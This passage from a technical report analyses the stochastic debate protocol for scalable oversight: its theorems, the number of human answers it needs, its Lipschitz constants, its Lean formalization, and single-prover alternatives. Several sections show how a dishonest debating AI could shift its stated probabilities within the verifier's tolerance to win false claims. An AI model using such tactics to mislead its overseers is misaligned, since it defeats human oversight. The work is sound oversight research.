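The raters don't see the other 59 studies or the statistics. If A wins on this one question, V accepts the claim about caffeine without looking at anything else. V relies on B having chosen the question. If the claim is false and B plays honestly, B objects only to a probability that looks wrong by B's own estimate.

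V can settle other objections without raters. The instructions require trials to last at least six weeks. If A includes a four-week trial, B can stop the debate there, and V only has to compare two numbers. B can also stop the debate at an arithmetic error in the statistics, and V can check the calculation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 states that if a K-Lipschitz machine M decides a question in T steps, using oracle questions of length l, this protocol decides the same question with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. This means a true claim wins at least 60% of the time if A is honest, and a false claim wins at most 40% of the time if B is honest, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

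The following table compares its resource use with that of the two protocols for fixed answers, omitting constant factors. S is the size of M's memory.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human answers | Completeness and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, without cross-examination (Theorem 5.1) | T log T | S log T | constant | 1 and 0 |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | T log T | l log T | constant | 1 and 0 |
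| Random answers, with cross-examination (Theorem 6.2) | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | 3/5 and 2/5 |

The entries in the last row follow from the steps of the protocol. To state a probability accurately enough, an honest A draws a number of simulated answers proportional to d² log T and averages them. An honest B does the same to check A's figure. Since d is proportional to K, this comes to K² T log T over T steps. V samples at only one step, so it has one chance to make a mistake instead of T and doesn't need the factor of log T. V spends the rest of its time reading the question.

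If K stays the same as the computation grows, so does the number of human answers. A contract ten times as long takes slightly more than ten times as much work from the debaters, but no more answers from people. If K grows with T, the saving shrinks, and it disappears once K reaches about the square root of T, because K² then equals T. For a computation of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, K has to be well below a thousand to save many human answers.

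Although the protocol checks every probability strictly, its success rate is only 3/5 because the debate reproduces a single run of M, which may give the wrong verdict almost a third of the time. Estimation errors lower the success rate a little further. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the error.

Unlike earlier results, this one limits the honest debater's work. The 2018 model gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so a protocol could count as a success even if the honest side had to search through every possible solution to win, which no real system could do. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and can win even if its opponent has more computing power. Each debate is a zero-sum game in which A's payoff is the probability that V accepts, and the side with the correct answer always has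 a strategy it can feasibly compute that wins at least 60% of the time.

### When A proposes the solution

So far, the researcher has supplied the instructions. More often, someone will ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students and leave the method to the AI system. Theorem 7.2 extends the result to this case.

A first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness in complexity theory. Here the witness would be a research plan with a justification for each part. M is now a procedure for checking solutions. It asks people whether each part of the justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. A and B debate what M would output as before, with the same resource requirements and the same probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5.

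The extension needs two conditions. If the claim is true, M must accept at least one solution with probability above 2/3. If the claim is false, M must accept every possible solution with probability below 1/3, even one that looks persuasive. The proof is then immediate, because when the claim is false, A can only offer bad solutions, and B can defeat any of them in the earlier protocol.

The theorem counts the work of defending a solution but not the work of finding it, because an honest A receives the witness as part of its input. Designing a good study may take far longer than checking the design. In practice, a rejection may therefore mean either that the claim is false or that A failed to find a plan that would have supported it.

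People must also be able to check the solution, given enough time. If a system reaches a correct answer through steps that nobody could follow even after reading them all, there is no suitable M and the theorem doesn't apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this case among their open problems.

### Predicting what people will say

When M consults the oracle, A and B rely on their own predictions of how people would answer. The model assumes that they can make these predictions, but not that they report them honestly. V must get its answers from real people, because the purpose is to make sure that people would agree with the result.

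A's predictions have to be very accurate. In the proof, A's stated probability is within 1/(8d) of the true probability at nearly every step. For K = 1 that is 1/1200, less than a tenth of a percentage point. If A defends a true claim in good faith but says 75% when the true probability is 74%, B can stop the debate and will probably win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption "may attribute too much power to these systems", and ask whether provers with only an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

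Current models are a long way from this accuracy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' predictions with human answers to large social surveys. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers much better than the answers of individual people, and did best when asked directly for the distribution. On one survey, asking directly gave a Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and human answers (a measure that is 0 for identical distributions) of 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when each model gave single answers. Even a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to an error of roughly ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question where 75% of people say yes. That is more than a hundred times what the proof allows for K = 1, although the study describes the better result as essentially the human distribution. This comparison is only a rough guide, because answering survey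 questions is a rather different task from judging whether a study is flawed.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models describe a distribution of human answers more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled repeatedly. The exceptions were models built to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling and last at stating the distribution. In the proof, A gets its probability by sampling, but for most current models it would be better to ask for the probability directly.

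### Training and deployment

During training, two copies of a pretrained model play A and B and learn to win debates against each other. They also get better at predicting human answers. Since only V's questions go to human raters, developers can train the models on longer tasks without needing more human answers per debate, as long as K stays the same.

The theorem guarantees that an honest winning strategy exists and that the honest debater has enough compute to carry it out. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe only what they expect "if training succeeds".

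The protocol can miss a mistake that A and B share. If both expect 75% of people to see a flaw in a study, but the real figure is 60%, B has no reason to object and V never asks anybody. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the honest debater knows the true frequencies. Training could correct the error if B tried an objection it expected to lose, because B would then win the debate and could learn from it.

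After training, the model still runs the debate on each task, but without human raters. Users trust A's output unless B objects. If A and B still share a mistake after training, B won't object to it and no new human answers will correct it, so it goes unnoticed.

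## Why does the guarantee hold, and how large is the fixed number?

Suppose 75% of people would see a flaw in a study, but A states 75.05% and B lets this pass. The joint random number then makes the next bit 1 with probability 75.05%, as it would be if 75.05% of people saw the flaw. A debate that B never stops is therefore a run of M with a slightly altered oracle. By the Lipschitz condition, if each of the oracle's probabilities changes by less than 1/d, the chance that M outputs 1 changes by less than K/d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, so the change is below 1/150.

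The rest of the proof of Theorem 6.2 deals with the debates that B does stop and the sampling errors that all three parties make.

### The thresholds

Nobody in the debate knows the true probabilities exactly, so at each step an honest debater estimates the probability by averaging 192d² ln(100T) simulated answers. If B stops the debate, V averages 192d² ln 100 real answers.

The paper uses a tail bound under which the average of N answers is off by s or more with probability less than 2exp(−s²N/3). With the sample sizes above, each estimate is within 1/(8d) of the truth, except with probability 1/(50T) for a debater, which makes T estimates, and 1/50 for V, which makes one.

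All the other thresholds in the proof are multiples of 1/(8d):

| Threshold | In percentage points, for K = 1 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(8d) | 0.08 | accuracy of a single estimate |
| 1/(4d) | 0.17 | V decides against A if its own estimate differs from A's figure by this much |
| 3/(8d) | 0.25 | if A's error is smaller than this, B almost never stops |
| 1/(2d) | 0.33 | B stops if its own estimate differs from A's figure by this much |
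| 3/(4d) | 0.50 | if A's error is at least this large, B almost always stops |

B stops the debate only when it sees a larger difference than V requires, because B loses if V doesn't confirm the error. If B sees a difference of 1/(2d) and its estimate is accurate to within 1/(8d), A's true error is at least 3/(8d). V's estimate may also be off by 1/(8d), which still leaves the 1/(4d) that V requires.

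### When the claim is true

Suppose A is honest and B will do anything to win. A's figure is within 1/(8d) of the truth, and V's estimate very probably is too. If so, the two differ by less than 1/(4d), and V sides with A. A therefore wins with probability at least 49/50 whenever B stops the debate.

B can still use everything that has happened so far to decide when to stop, so the proof works backwards from the last step. At the end V outputs the last bit, so A's chance of winning is either 1 or 0. At an earlier step, suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if the next bit is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0, and A states 3/4. Unless B stops, A's chance is then 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is also the chance that M outputs 1 from here if the oracle answers "yes" with the probability A stated. With each step back through the debate, the proof sets one more of the altered oracle's probabilities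 to the one A stated.

Stopping helps B only at points where A would otherwise win with probability above 49/50. To allow for this, the proof compares the debate with a machine M′, which runs like M but changes a final 1 to 0 with probability 1/50. Since M′ never outputs 1 with probability above 49/50, B can't use stopping to push A's chance of winning below the chance that M′ outputs 1.

M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true. The altered oracle costs at most 1/150. The switch to M′ costs a factor of 49/50, and so does the risk that one of A's T estimates is inaccurate. A therefore wins with probability at least

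(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which is above 3/5.

### When the claim is false

Now B is honest and A can state whatever it likes. What happens at a step depends on how far A's figure is from the truth:

- If the error is below 3/(8d), B stops only if its own estimate is off by more than 1/(8d), which has a probability below 1/(50T). Otherwise the run continues with a small alteration.
- If the error is between 3/(8d) and 3/(4d), B may or may not stop. If it does, V rejects A's figure with probability at least 49/50. If it doesn't, the alteration is still smaller than 1/d.
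- If the error is 3/(4d) or more, B fails to stop with probability below 1/(50T), and V then fails to confirm the error with probability below 1/50. A wins with probability at most 1/25.

So a large lie pays only for an A whose chance of winning has already fallen below 1/25. The proof covers that case with an optimistic machine, which changes a final 0 to 1 one time in 25. The same backward argument then bounds the probability that V accepts the false claim by

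1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is M's own error, and the second is the effect of the altered oracle. The third comes from the optimistic machine, and the fourth comes from the T occasions on which B might stop by mistake. The sum is exactly 2/5 because d is 150K; a smaller multiple of K would make the second term larger.

### Where one altered oracle is not enough

One gap in the backward argument concerns routine steps, where M doesn't consult the oracle and the next bit follows from the earlier ones. Even at these steps, the proof replaces the oracle's answer to the current question with A's stated probability. Under the protocol as written, A can state 99.9% at a routine step where the correct value is 100%, because V tolerates an error of 0.1 percentage points for K = 1. After a thousand such steps, the run contains one wrong bit on average, and the Lipschitz condition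 doesn't cover errors of this kind. This is easy to fix by having B and V accept only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at routine steps.

Repeated questions are harder to handle. The oracle in the Lipschitz condition has one probability per question, but A may state one figure the first time M asks a question and a different one the next time. Overwriting the first answer then also changes the later one, so the backward argument no longer holds.

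A counterexample (this report's, not the paper's) shows that the protocol itself can fail here, not only the proof. M asks people the same question two million times, and people are evenly split on it. M outputs 1 if the first million answers contain at least 1,000 more yeses than the second million. An ordinary run of M outputs 1 about 8% of the time, so the claim that M outputs 1 is false. A change in the oracle's probability affects both halves alike, so M easily satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1. But A can state a probability of 50.1% throughout the first half and 49.9% throughout the second. Both figures are within V's tolerance, so B would lose by stopping. The first half then has 2,000 more yeses than the second on average, and V accepts the false claim about 92% of the time, while the theorem allows 40%.

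The protocol can fail even if M never repeats a question. The proof uses the same altered oracle whichever way each bit comes out, but A can state different later probabilities in the two cases. Suppose M asks one question on which people are evenly split, then a million others of the same kind, and checks whether the majority agrees with the first answer. M does all this twice, with new questions the second time, and outputs 1 if there was agreement both times. M satisfies the condition with K = 2 and outputs 1 in a quarter of ordinary runs. But each time, A sees the first answer before stating the next million probabilities. If A shifts each of them towards that answer by 0.05 percentage points, which is within the tolerance, M outputs 1 about 71% of the time.

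The proof does work if the altered oracle may depend on the whole transcript so far, provided that the Lipschitz condition also holds for such oracles. This stricter condition raises K to more than 800 in both counterexamples, and since the number of human answers grows with K², the protocol then no longer reduces the number of answers needed. Some other machines are unaffected. For example, a machine that asks a thousand questions and outputs one of the answers at random still has a K of about 1.

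Getting each probability from a separate copy of A that sees only the question might also repair the protocol, because that copy couldn't adjust the probability to the step or to earlier answers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) encountered a related difficulty with a different protocol, in which B may overrule a small share of the oracle's answers. One can't simply divide B's allowance among the branches of a computation, because the questions in different branches can overlap.

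### The machine-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a formal version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and formalizing it a fun exercise. According to the paper, the main purpose of the formalization was to learn Lean 4.

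In the Lean code, A, B and V become Alice, Bob and Vera. Alice receives the transcript so far and returns a probability. Bob receives both and accepts or rejects the probability. If he accepts, the program draws the next bit with that probability, using outside randomness instead of the two numbers from copies of the debaters. If he rejects, Vera gives the verdict and the debate ends. Bob therefore decides before the bit is drawn, whereas in the paper B sees the bit first.

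Alice, Bob and Vera all receive the whole transcript at every step. If the oracle's question is also the whole transcript, as this design suggests, then no question can occur twice, and different continuations never share a question. The altered oracle can then differ at every point of every run, which resolves the gaps about repeated questions and continuations. The code has no separate rule for routine steps, so K would also have to cover small alterations at those steps, which could make it very large for a long calculation. On this reading, the formal theorem is sound but covers fewer machines with a small K than the paper's wording suggests.

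Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in an index of Lean packages, lists correctness as the main result the computer has checked, meaning that the honest side wins often enough. The formal version measures time only by each player's questions to the oracle, which a separate file counts, and leaves out memory. It also lets fewer things vary in its definition of the Lipschitz condition, which the page describes as a slight strengthening of the theorem.

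Irving posted a picture of the Lean theorem with the text "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", and explained to a reader that both numbers are probabilities of success and only have to exceed 1/2. A soundness of 3/5 here means that an honest B defeats a false claim at least 60% of the time, which is equivalent to the paper's 2/5.

The numerical constants differ as well, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. The figures below use the constants printed in the paper, which Holland and colleagues repeat in their account of the protocol.

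### Nearly twenty million answers

For K = 1, d is 150, and V needs

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

human answers to one disputed question. At ten seconds per answer, that is about 55,000 hours of work. For K = 10 the number rises to about two billion. The debaters' simulated answers are even more numerous. With a million steps and K = 1, an honest debater simulates about 80 million answers each time M consults the oracle.

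V collects human answers only if B stops the debate, so each debate requires at most 19.9 million answers. But in training, every debate that B stops could require that many, and it produces only one training signal.

By Hoeffding's bound, the majority verdict of 231 debates is right at least 99% of the time. If B stops all of them, V needs about 4.6 billion answers. It's safest to hold the debates one after another, because the theorem limits a dishonest debater's chance of winning each new debate whatever its strategy, even one based on earlier debates. The chance of a wrong majority is then no higher than if the debates were independent.

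One could instead run M itself, with real people answering its questions. By the same bound, the majority verdict of 83 runs is right 99% of the time. The debates need fewer human answers than those 83 runs only if each run involves more than about 55 million questions. A thousand-clause contract would involve far fewer questions per run.

"Constant" here means only that the number of answers doesn't depend on T. The number may still be large, and K may grow with the length of the instructions.

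### How much of the number is necessary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't try to make the constant small. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes the stricter Lipschitz condition, with exact values at routine steps, so that the proof works.

The first way to reduce the number of answers is to use a tighter tail bound. Hoeffding's bound for an average has 2s²N in the exponent where the paper has s²N/3, so V can reach the same reliability with a sixth of the answers. That is 32d² ln 100 answers, or 3.3 million for K = 1.

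A larger saving comes from d. The proof allows the altered oracle to move M's output by only 1/150, although M's verdict advantage is at least 1/6. With d = 20K the allowance is 1/20, and V needs about 59,000K² answers. Completeness is then

(2/3 − 1/20) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.59,

and soundness is

1/3 + 1/20 + 1/25 + 1/50 ≈ 0.44.

Two roundings in the proof also make the guarantee weaker than necessary. The thresholds keep the alteration below 1/(8d) when A is honest and below 3/(4d) when B is honest, but the proof uses 1/d in both cases. It also counts the full 1/25 for the optimistic machine, although that machine changes only runs that end in 0. Without these roundings, the same 59,000K² answers give a completeness of 0.63 and a soundness of 0.42.

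For K = 1, the savings add up as follows. The last two columns give the number of debates that Hoeffding's bound requires for 99% reliability and the number of human answers those debates need if B stops every one.

| Version of the proof | d | Answers per disputed question | Completeness | Soundness | Debates | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 150 | 19.9 million | 0.60 | 0.40 | 231 | 4.6 billion |
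| Hoeffding's bound | 150 | 3.3 million | 0.60 | 0.40 | 231 | 770 million |
| Hoeffding's bound, smaller d | 20 | 59,000 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 718 | 42 million |
| The same without the roundings | 20 | 59,000 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 327 | 19 million |
| An even smaller d | 8 | 9,400 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 2,559 | 24 million |

In the last row, each debate takes little work, but soundness is so close to one half that V needs thousands of debates, so the total work goes up again.

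With d = 20, all the debates needed for 99% reliability together take about as many answers as a single disputed question does under the published constants. Debate needs fewer answers than having people answer all of M's questions once a run of M involves more than about 230,000 questions, rather than the 55 million required with those constants. The debaters' task is also easier, because their estimates can be off by up to 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.08.

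None of this removes the factor K². If a shift of 1/K in one probability can change the verdict, V must be able to detect a shift of about that size. When people are almost evenly split, this takes on the order of K² answers, however V combines them.

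## Which computations stay correct when every answer is slightly off?

The number of human answers in the stochastic debate theorem grows with K², where K measures how much M's output changes when the oracle's probabilities shift slightly. Raising K from 1 to 100 multiplies the number of answers by ten thousand. Whether the theorem saves any human effort on a task depends mostly on K, which depends on how M combines the answers.

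### The condition

In Definition 6.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call M K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

max over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here O is actual human judgement, and O′ is any altered version of it. The right-hand side is K times the largest shift in answer probability on any question z. The left-hand side is the largest resulting change, on any input x, in M's probability of outputting 1. If K is 5 and no answer probability shifts by more than 0.001, M's probability of outputting 1 changes by less than half a percentage point on every input.

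A machine M that asks q questions never needs a K much above q. If M runs once with O and once with O′, using the same random numbers, and the oracles' probabilities differ by at most s, then each answer differs with probability at most s. The two runs therefore differ at any point with probability at most qs. M can ask at most T questions in T steps, so K is at most of order T. As noted earlier, debate saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard constant K as the most interesting case.

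Holland and colleagues keep this condition unchanged. Other protocols replace it. For example, Chen and colleagues require robustness to a small fraction of wrong answers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a stability condition.

### Four small machines

The simplest machine asks one question and outputs the answer. Its output shifts exactly as much as the answer does, so K is 1 (or just above 1, because the inequality is strict).

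The second machine asks n questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is "yes". As in the earlier example, lowering each of 1,000 probabilities from 1 to 0.999 reduces the output probability from 1 to about 0.37, a drop about 630 times the size of the shift. As the shift gets smaller, this ratio approaches 1,000, the number of questions, so K is n.

The third machine outputs 1 if the number of yes answers is odd, and K is again n. If all n answers are certain, shifting each one by s changes the output probability by (1 − (1 − 2s)^n)/2. For 1,000 answers and a shift of 0.001, the change is 0.43, so the output is little better than a coin toss.

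The fourth machine outputs the majority of n answers. A single answer affects the output only if the others are tied, which has a probability of about 0.8 divided by the square root of n when people are evenly split. Summing over all n answers gives a K of about 0.8 times the square root of n, or about 25 for 1,001 answers.

If each answer instead has a constant advantage g, the majority is hard to overturn. The output changes little until the shift is close to g, and it can never change by more than 1, so K is at most 1/g for any number of answers. With 1,001 answers, each 60% likely to be correct (g = 0.1), K is about 7.5, and it approaches 10 as the number of answers grows.

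| Machine | Probability of each answer | Change in output for a shift of 0.001 | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | any | 0.001 | 1 |
| All of 1,000 answers must be yes | 1 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| Is the number of yeses among 1,000 odd? | 0 or 1 | 0.43 | 1,000 |
| Majority of 1,001 answers | 0.5 | 0.025 | 25 |
| Majority of 1,001 answers | 0.6 | practically 0 | 7.5 |

The second and third machines have a smaller K when the answers are less certain, but only where they no longer decide anything. If the second machine decides its question, it outputs 1 on a good input with probability above 2/3. Each answer then decides the verdict whenever all the others are "yes", which also happens more than 2/3 of the time, so K is more than 2n/3. A similar calculation for the odd-or-even machine gives more than n/3. The theorem therefore doesn't help with either machine, because K is too large whenever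 the machine is right often enough for the theorem to apply.

### Counting the answers that matter

The calculation for the majority used a general rule called the Margulis–Russo formula. An answer is pivotal in a given run if changing it alone would reverse M's output. If an extra "yes" can never turn M's output from 1 to 0, then for small shifts K is the average number of pivotal answers in a run. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) states the formula for answers that all have the same probability, and *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) proves it by first giving each answer its own probability. Separate probabilities suit human judgement better, because people agree more on some questions than on others.

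For machines that don't meet the condition about extra yeses, the average number of pivotal answers is only an upper limit. The odd-or-even machine is one example. Every answer it receives is pivotal, but if the answers are fair coin tosses, the output is 1 half the time and small shifts in their probabilities have almost no effect.

Gu and colleagues call the number of pivotal answers on a particular input the sensitivity at that input. Their total influence is the average sensitivity over completely random inputs. It is low for the check "are all clauses in order?" because a random contract is full of faults, so changing one answer rarely changes the result. Here, however, we have to average using the probabilities with which people actually give each answer. On a contract everyone approves of, every answer is pivotal. The same check therefore needs few repetitions to overcome noise, but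 has the largest possible K.

Two exercises in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) show where high values of K can occur among machines for which extra yeses never hurt, when each answer is yes with the same probability p. At p = 1/2, no such machine has more pivotal answers on average than the majority, and at any other fixed p the average is at most a constant times the square root of n. The average can reach order n only if p changes with n, as when p = 1 − 1/n for the second machine, so the most fragile of these machines are the ones that rely on near-unanimous answers.

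### Repetition inside the computation

If each answer has an advantage, we can make M more stable by having it ask every question several times and use the majority answer. *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?* (Ben-David, Göös and colleagues, 2020) describes this standard construction, which relies on the union bound, but doesn't discuss debate or the Lipschitz condition. The calculations of K and of human answers below are original to this report.

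If a machine M asks 1,000 questions and people answer each correctly 70% of the time, then by Hoeffding's bound, taking the majority answer over 144 repetitions of each question keeps the total error below 1%. The exact binomial calculation gives 105 repetitions. Using 145 instead of 144 avoids ties. If M outputs 1 only when all 1,000 majorities say yes, then without repetition it would practically never accept a good input.

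With repetition, the accuracy of every answer can fall from 70% to about 61% before M fails almost every time. The output drops by nearly 1 over this shift of 0.09, so K is about 11. If M combines the 1,000 majorities in some other way, K is at most about 14, provided that correct answers to all the questions determine the verdict.

If M uses only enough repetitions to reach a 1% error, K still rises slowly with the number of questions. With about four times as many repetitions, K stays at or below 10 for any number of questions, because the total error stays below 1% even if the accuracy drops to 60%.

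Repetition also closes the gap in the proof that let A state different probabilities each time M repeated a question. Ben-David and colleagues cite Feige and colleagues' distinction between a static adversary, which sets one error rate for all answers, and a dynamic one, which can choose a new rate at every point in the procedure. A dishonest A is like a dynamic adversary that must stay within V's tolerance. The union bound still holds, because it only requires each answer to be right with at least some minimum probability, however A chooses the shifts.

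Repeating each question 145 times raises M's total from 1,000 questions to 145,000. The debaters, A and B, do the extra work of simulating them, and V still checks only one. That work can be modest, because all 145 repetitions of a question have the same probability, which an honest debater needs to estimate only once.

The published constants require about 20 trillion human answers to one disputed question for K = 1,000, and 2.4 billion for K = 11. Most of the 2.4 billion are also unnecessary, because the definition covers every altered oracle, while the proof needs only that shifts smaller than 1/d change M's output by less than 1/150. The machine with 145 repetitions meets this requirement with d = 40 instead of 1,650. This reduces the 2.4 billion answers to 1.4 million, though running the machine directly on people would take only 145,000.

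When there is an advantage on every question, the debaters can use a far more efficient method that doesn't depend on K. Suppose at least 70% of people agree on each question that M may ask, and define the correct answer as the one most people would give. That answer never varies, so the debaters can use the simple protocol for fixed answers. The only change is that V puts the disputed question to 31 people instead of one and takes the majority answer.

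At this accuracy, a majority of 31 people is right more than 99% of the time. The honest side therefore wins at least 99% of debates, however many queries M makes. The debaters now only need to know which answer most people would give, rather than predict percentages to within a tenth of a point.

So the stochastic protocol, which takes millions of answers, is worth using only when people are nearly evenly split on some of M's questions. On those questions, 31 people can't reliably identify the majority answer, and neither can A or B.

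### Pooled evidence and long chains

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the Lipschitz condition by arguing that a computation without it is hardly meaningful. Any estimate of what people would say contains small errors. If they can reverse the verdict, there is little point in computing it accurately, even with real human data.

The argument works well for pooled evidence. Suppose a simplified version of the caffeine meta-analysis starts from 60 studies, of which 40 favour caffeine and 20 don't. For each study, M queries one person on whether it has a clear flaw. M leaves out the studies that get a "yes" and outputs 1 if most of the rest favour caffeine. If people are evenly split on whether each study is flawed, M keeps on average 20 studies in favour and 10 against, and outputs 1 about 99% of the time. To overturn this, the probability of leaving out a study would have to rise by about 17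 percentage points for favourable studies and fall by as much for unfavourable ones. K is just under 4, and it approaches 6 as more studies are added in the same proportions, while the number of questions grows without limit.

None of the 60 answers has any advantage here, so the method with 31 people would fail. The Lipschitz condition holds easily because no single study matters much. The stochastic theorem is the right tool for this kind of task.

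Still, a verifier may not need debaters for a plain count like this one. V could pick a few hundred studies at random from a very large set and ask people about those. Debate is more useful when simple sampling won't work, for instance because a few large studies have most of the statistical weight, or when finding and analysing the studies takes thousands of routine steps that V could leave to the debaters.

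The contract is different because one misplaced comma can matter, so every passage can be pivotal. A machine that asks one person about each clause and requires every answer to be "yes" has a K close to the number of clauses. For this machine, the theorem doesn't give a number of human answers that is independent of the contract's length. A mathematical proof has the same structure, and so does any plan in which one bad step ruins the result.

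Checking a contract is still meaningful, but the instructions are badly written. If 99.9% of people approve each of 1,000 clauses, most of us would call the contract sound, yet the machine rejects it 63% of the time because one disapproval is enough to reject the whole document. It would be better to require that *most* people approve each clause. The method with 31 people then works for contracts of any length, as long as no clause divides people too evenly.

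Neither method can handle a long chain with even one evenly divided step. If half of all readers think that clause 412 is faulty and everyone approves the rest, a machine that asks one person per clause accepts the contract half the time, and so does a machine that takes a majority vote on each clause. Neither machine decides whether the contract is in order, so no version of the theorem applies. A lawyer would probably send the clause back to be rewritten, and M could do the same by rejecting any contract with a clause that fewer than, say, 70% of people approve. But a clause with exactly 70% approval would then cause the same problem.

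Most real reasoning mixes the two structures. In the full meta-analysis, M pools the studies but may also query the oracle about whether the search terms were adequate and whether exam scores are a fair measure of learning. A "no" to either might invalidate the whole analysis. Each such question adds at most 1 to K. If the pooled part has a K of 4, five such questions bring the total to at most about 9.

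### Estimating K for a task in ordinary language

A developer has to choose K before running the protocol, because V's tolerance depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't describe how to find K for a set of written instructions.

The simplest way to bound K is to count the questions that require human judgement. If V checks routine steps exactly, K is at most about that number, however much routine work lies between the questions. Instructions with ten judgement calls and a million lines of arithmetic have a K of at most about 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound of order T is far too pessimistic for such a task.

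When there are thousands of judgement calls, a developer can estimate the number of pivotal answers by simulation. An AI model carries out the instructions, predicting the human answers. In each run, the developer reverses one answer chosen at random, lets the model finish from there, and checks whether the reversal changed the verdict. If there are 10,000 judgement calls and the verdict changes in one run out of a thousand, the average number of pivotal answers, K, is about 10. Estimating K to within about 10% requires seeing around a hundred such changes, which takes around 100,000 runs. This uses a lot of computation but no human time.

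Such an estimate applies only to small shifts from the predicted answers. To cover the whole range that V tolerates, the developer should repeat the test with the predicted probabilities moved by the full tolerance. Moving each one up or down at random is a poor test because most of the effects cancel. For 1,000 equally important answers, random shifts typically change the verdict's probability about one-thirtieth as much as shifts that all push it in the same direction, which a dishonest A would try to produce.

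Fortunately, the estimate can be rough. If the true K is r times the assumed one, the term 1/150 in the proof becomes r/150. With the published constants, soundness stays below one half as long as r is less than 16, and completeness stays above one half for even larger r. If K is really ten times what the developer assumed, soundness is still at most 0.46 and completeness at least 0.57. The verdict advantage is then smaller, so V needs more debates to reach the same reliability, but the protocol still works. (This again assumes the stricter condition, under which the altered oracle may depend on the transcript.)

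Ensuring that the estimate holds for every input is harder, because the definition takes the maximum over all x and a developer can test only some of them. An average contract may have a low K while an unusual one has a chain of cross-references in which every clause depends on the one before.

The problem is worse when A proposes the solution, because A's research plan is then part of M's input. A dishonest A can look for the plan on which M is most fragile, such as one that replaces a pool of 60 studies with a chain of 60 inferences, and then exploit V's tolerance at every link. The developer can prevent this by instructing M to reject any plan with more than, say, 20 judgement calls, so that K is at most about 20 whatever plan A writes. M will then also reject sound plans that need more than 20.

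## Is a second debater needed, and what do other protocols assume about errors?

In every protocol so far, V relies on B to point to the step that needs checking. Chen and colleagues think this assumes too much. Developers must get both AI systems to argue in earnest, the systems must be equally capable, and one must be truthful. Chen and colleagues worry most about the last condition, because it depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

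The point about equal abilities applies less to the 2023 protocols, because in them an honest debater that can carry out M beats even an opponent with unlimited computing power. But V still has no protection if neither debater is honest. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a protocol with one untrusted prover.

### Why classical proofs fail with a black box

The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved in the early 1990s, shows that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory. It doesn't carry over to computations that consult human judgement because it doesn't *relativise*, meaning that it can fail when the computation, the prover and the verifier may all consult the same black box.

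The classical method turns the computation into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "P and Q" becomes P × Q, and "not P" becomes 1 − P. We can then evaluate the formula at other numbers, where it has no logical meaning but lies are easy to catch. Suppose a prover changes one bit in a list of a million. A random sample of ten bits will almost certainly miss the change. But if we plot the bits by position and draw the lowest-degree polynomial curve through them, the changed list gives a different curve, which meets the original at fewer than a million points. Comparing the two curves at one number picked at random from a range of a trillion will therefore almost certainly expose the lie.

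V needs the correct value at the random point to make that comparison. It can compute this value from the program's code in an ordinary computation, but not when the computation relies on human judgement, because a person can say whether clause 412 is in order but has no answer for clause 412.5.

Debate avoids the problem because V asks people only questions that M would ask. In 2018, Irving and colleagues showed that two unlimited debaters can also settle every problem in PSPACE, and their theorem does relativise.

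Chen and colleagues have one protocol that keeps the arithmetic. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, V needs to query it only once, at a random point. They note that a standard construction turns any database into such an oracle. But the value at a random point depends on every entry in the database, so whoever answers V's query must have processed them all. A database operator could do this, but with human judgement it would mean collecting every answer first, which is the work V is trying to avoid.

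No single-prover method can work for every oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in a paper that Chen and colleagues summarise. Suppose M asks a thousand questions whose answers were fixed by coin tosses, and outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the output. The answers follow no pattern, so V can't learn anything about the last one from what A proves about the other 999. If A lies about one answer and V checks a hundred, V misses the lie nine times out of ten. To be safe, V has to check practically all of them, whereas an honest B would name the false answer. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, add that the impossibility result holds even if V can question A at length and only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

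### One prover, if the computation is robust

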